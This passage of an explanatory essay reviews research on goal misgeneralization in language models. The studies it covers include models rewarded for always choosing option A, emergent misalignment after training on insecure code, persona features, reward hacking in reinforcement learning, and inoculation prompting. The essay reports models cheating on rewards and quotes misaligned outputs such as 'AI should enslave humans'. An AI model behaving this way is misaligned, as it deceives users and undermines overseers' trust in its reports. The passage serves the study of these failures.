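This remedy also requires developers to know which two things to separate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a method that requires less of that knowledge. The method concentrates training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that runs past coins does badly on levels where the coin has moved, so the method trains on those levels more often, even if they are rare. Presumably, the training process must still be able to generate them.

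Human ancestors had no equivalent of the 2% of unusual levels. If reliable contraception had been available to some of them for thousands of generations, selection might have favoured a stronger desire for children. The game also differs from contraception in that the experimenter, not the agent, separated the cue from its outcome.

### Language models that always choose A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded models only for choosing the correct option, which was always A. A model could therefore earn the same reward by always choosing A as by solving the problems. The researchers then tested the models with the correct answers in random positions.

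Many of the models had learned to choose A. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, not far above chance, and it chose A 94% of the time. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family mostly avoided this and kept their high accuracy. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the Llama model is bigger than one of the Qwen models that avoided it.

Some models worked out the correct answer in their written reasoning and chose A anyway. Another language model, acting as judge, found that Qwen2.5-3B did this on about 66% of the test questions. A stricter check for the correct number at the end of the reasoning put the rate at only 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but both figures are far higher than when the same model was trained with the correct answers in mixed positions (6% and 0%).

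These cases partly answer whether the model made an error, because its reasoning already contained the information it needed. They are weaker evidence of a goal than the CoinRun agent's behavior, which involves finding a way past obstacles. Choosing A takes no planning, so "always choose A" could be a habit.

The habit spread to other subjects. Mishra and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with A always correct, to choose between a harmful option and an honest one. They used a single question and sampled the answer 50 times. The model chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was A and never when it was B, which showed that it was following the options' position. Results from only the version with the harmful option as A could have suggested that the model had acquired bad values.

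Retraining with the correct answers in random positions fixed some models but not others. On a small set of 50 general-knowledge questions, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time, at least as often as before the retraining. Varying the training data after a model has learned a shortcut may therefore do less than varying it from the start. A developer who tested the models only on mathematics could also miss the remaining bias toward A.

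### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

The closest candidates for a new goal come from experiments in which a model learns one bad habit and then misbehaves in many other ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it offered violent advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same kind of training. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

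In one comparison, training on the same code didn't make the model broadly misaligned when the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intention makes the difference. Writing code that secretly endangers a user fits a malicious character, unlike writing a demonstration for students.

If a malicious character explains the effect, that character may already have been in the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features. They found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

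Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find out where such features come from. In four open models, they compared versions trained on harmful advice with versions trained on good advice, then artificially strengthened single features in the latter. Strengthening one feature that responds to attempts to make an assistant "evil" produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while training on harmful advice had produced at most 35%. Most of the carefully chosen features didn't have this effect, and features picked at random almost never did.

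Vetter and colleagues next searched a million web pages for text activating the 23 features that had produced misbehaviour. They found many stories about villains, domination and manipulation. This suggests that the models had learned these characters from human writing before they were trained on bad advice. If so, the new training made the assistant act like a character the model already knew, and "AI should enslave humans" imitates those stories rather than expressing a new goal.

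The evidence is limited because the web pages were a substitute for the models' real training data, which is secret, and because a page that activates a feature did not necessarily create it. Training on the human-written pages did not reliably cause coherent misbehaviour, even after Vetter and colleagues turned them into questions and answers. Training on machine-written question-and-answer pairs on the same themes did, in up to 10.83% of answers. Vetter and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can find only features that training has strengthened or weakened, so it would miss a truly new one. The study therefore supports an old origin for much of the misbehaviour but does not rule out new goals.

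It is also doubtful whether these models have a goal at all. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse, non-goal-directed". A model that praises a dictator in one answer and gives dangerous medical advice in the next isn't obviously working towards anything. Most of the evidence comes from answers to a few open-ended questions. These answers cannot show whether a model would overcome obstacles to a goal or refuse substitutes for it, as a mathematician devoted to one theorem might.

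### When models learn to cheat

A model that exploits loopholes in its training seems more likely to have a goal, because it at least pursues reward. In November 2025, Anthropic published a paper on whether this cheating, known as reward hacking, leads to broader misbehaviour. According to the forum post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic trained models on its real coding tasks, with additional training on synthetic documents, and found strong and consistent emergent misalignment.

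The post reports that reinforcement learning alone had a different result. Its model learned to cheat in some situations and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar ones, but it didn't become broadly misaligned. The synthetic documents might help explain the difference. Besides learning from rewards that cheating works, a model that has read about cheating may have learned what sort of character cheats. The documents are at most part of the explanation, though, because the two experiments differed in other ways and Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

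Emergent misalignment is often easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples, and Vetter and colleagues reduced misaligned answers to about 1% in some models by weakening a single feature. Stopping training early, which limits over-optimization, looks less promising here. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, the models kept improving at the narrow task while the broad misbehaviour grew, and there was no obvious stopping point that would have kept the narrow skill without the misbehaviour.

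Another remedy resembles the comparison in which the user asked for insecure code. Developers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, and remove it before using the model. Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that a single added instruction reduced unwanted side effects. Wichers and colleagues, in an independent 2025 paper with the same main title, found less reward hacking and less flattery of users. Their models also relied less on misleading correlations, so the technique may help with decoupled cues. But the behaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compares this to a hidden trigger, and proposes adding the instruction to only some of the examples.

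Language models most resemble people in how the patterns spread, because a model learns its characters from what people have written, much as people pick up ambitions from one another. But a person can keep caring about shrimp after she leaves the movement that taught her to. If a few hundred ordinary examples are enough to stop a model from talking about enslaving humanity, the model was probably playing a role. Because some models still chose A after retraining, there is reason to check whether the change holds on questions very different from the ones used to correct them.
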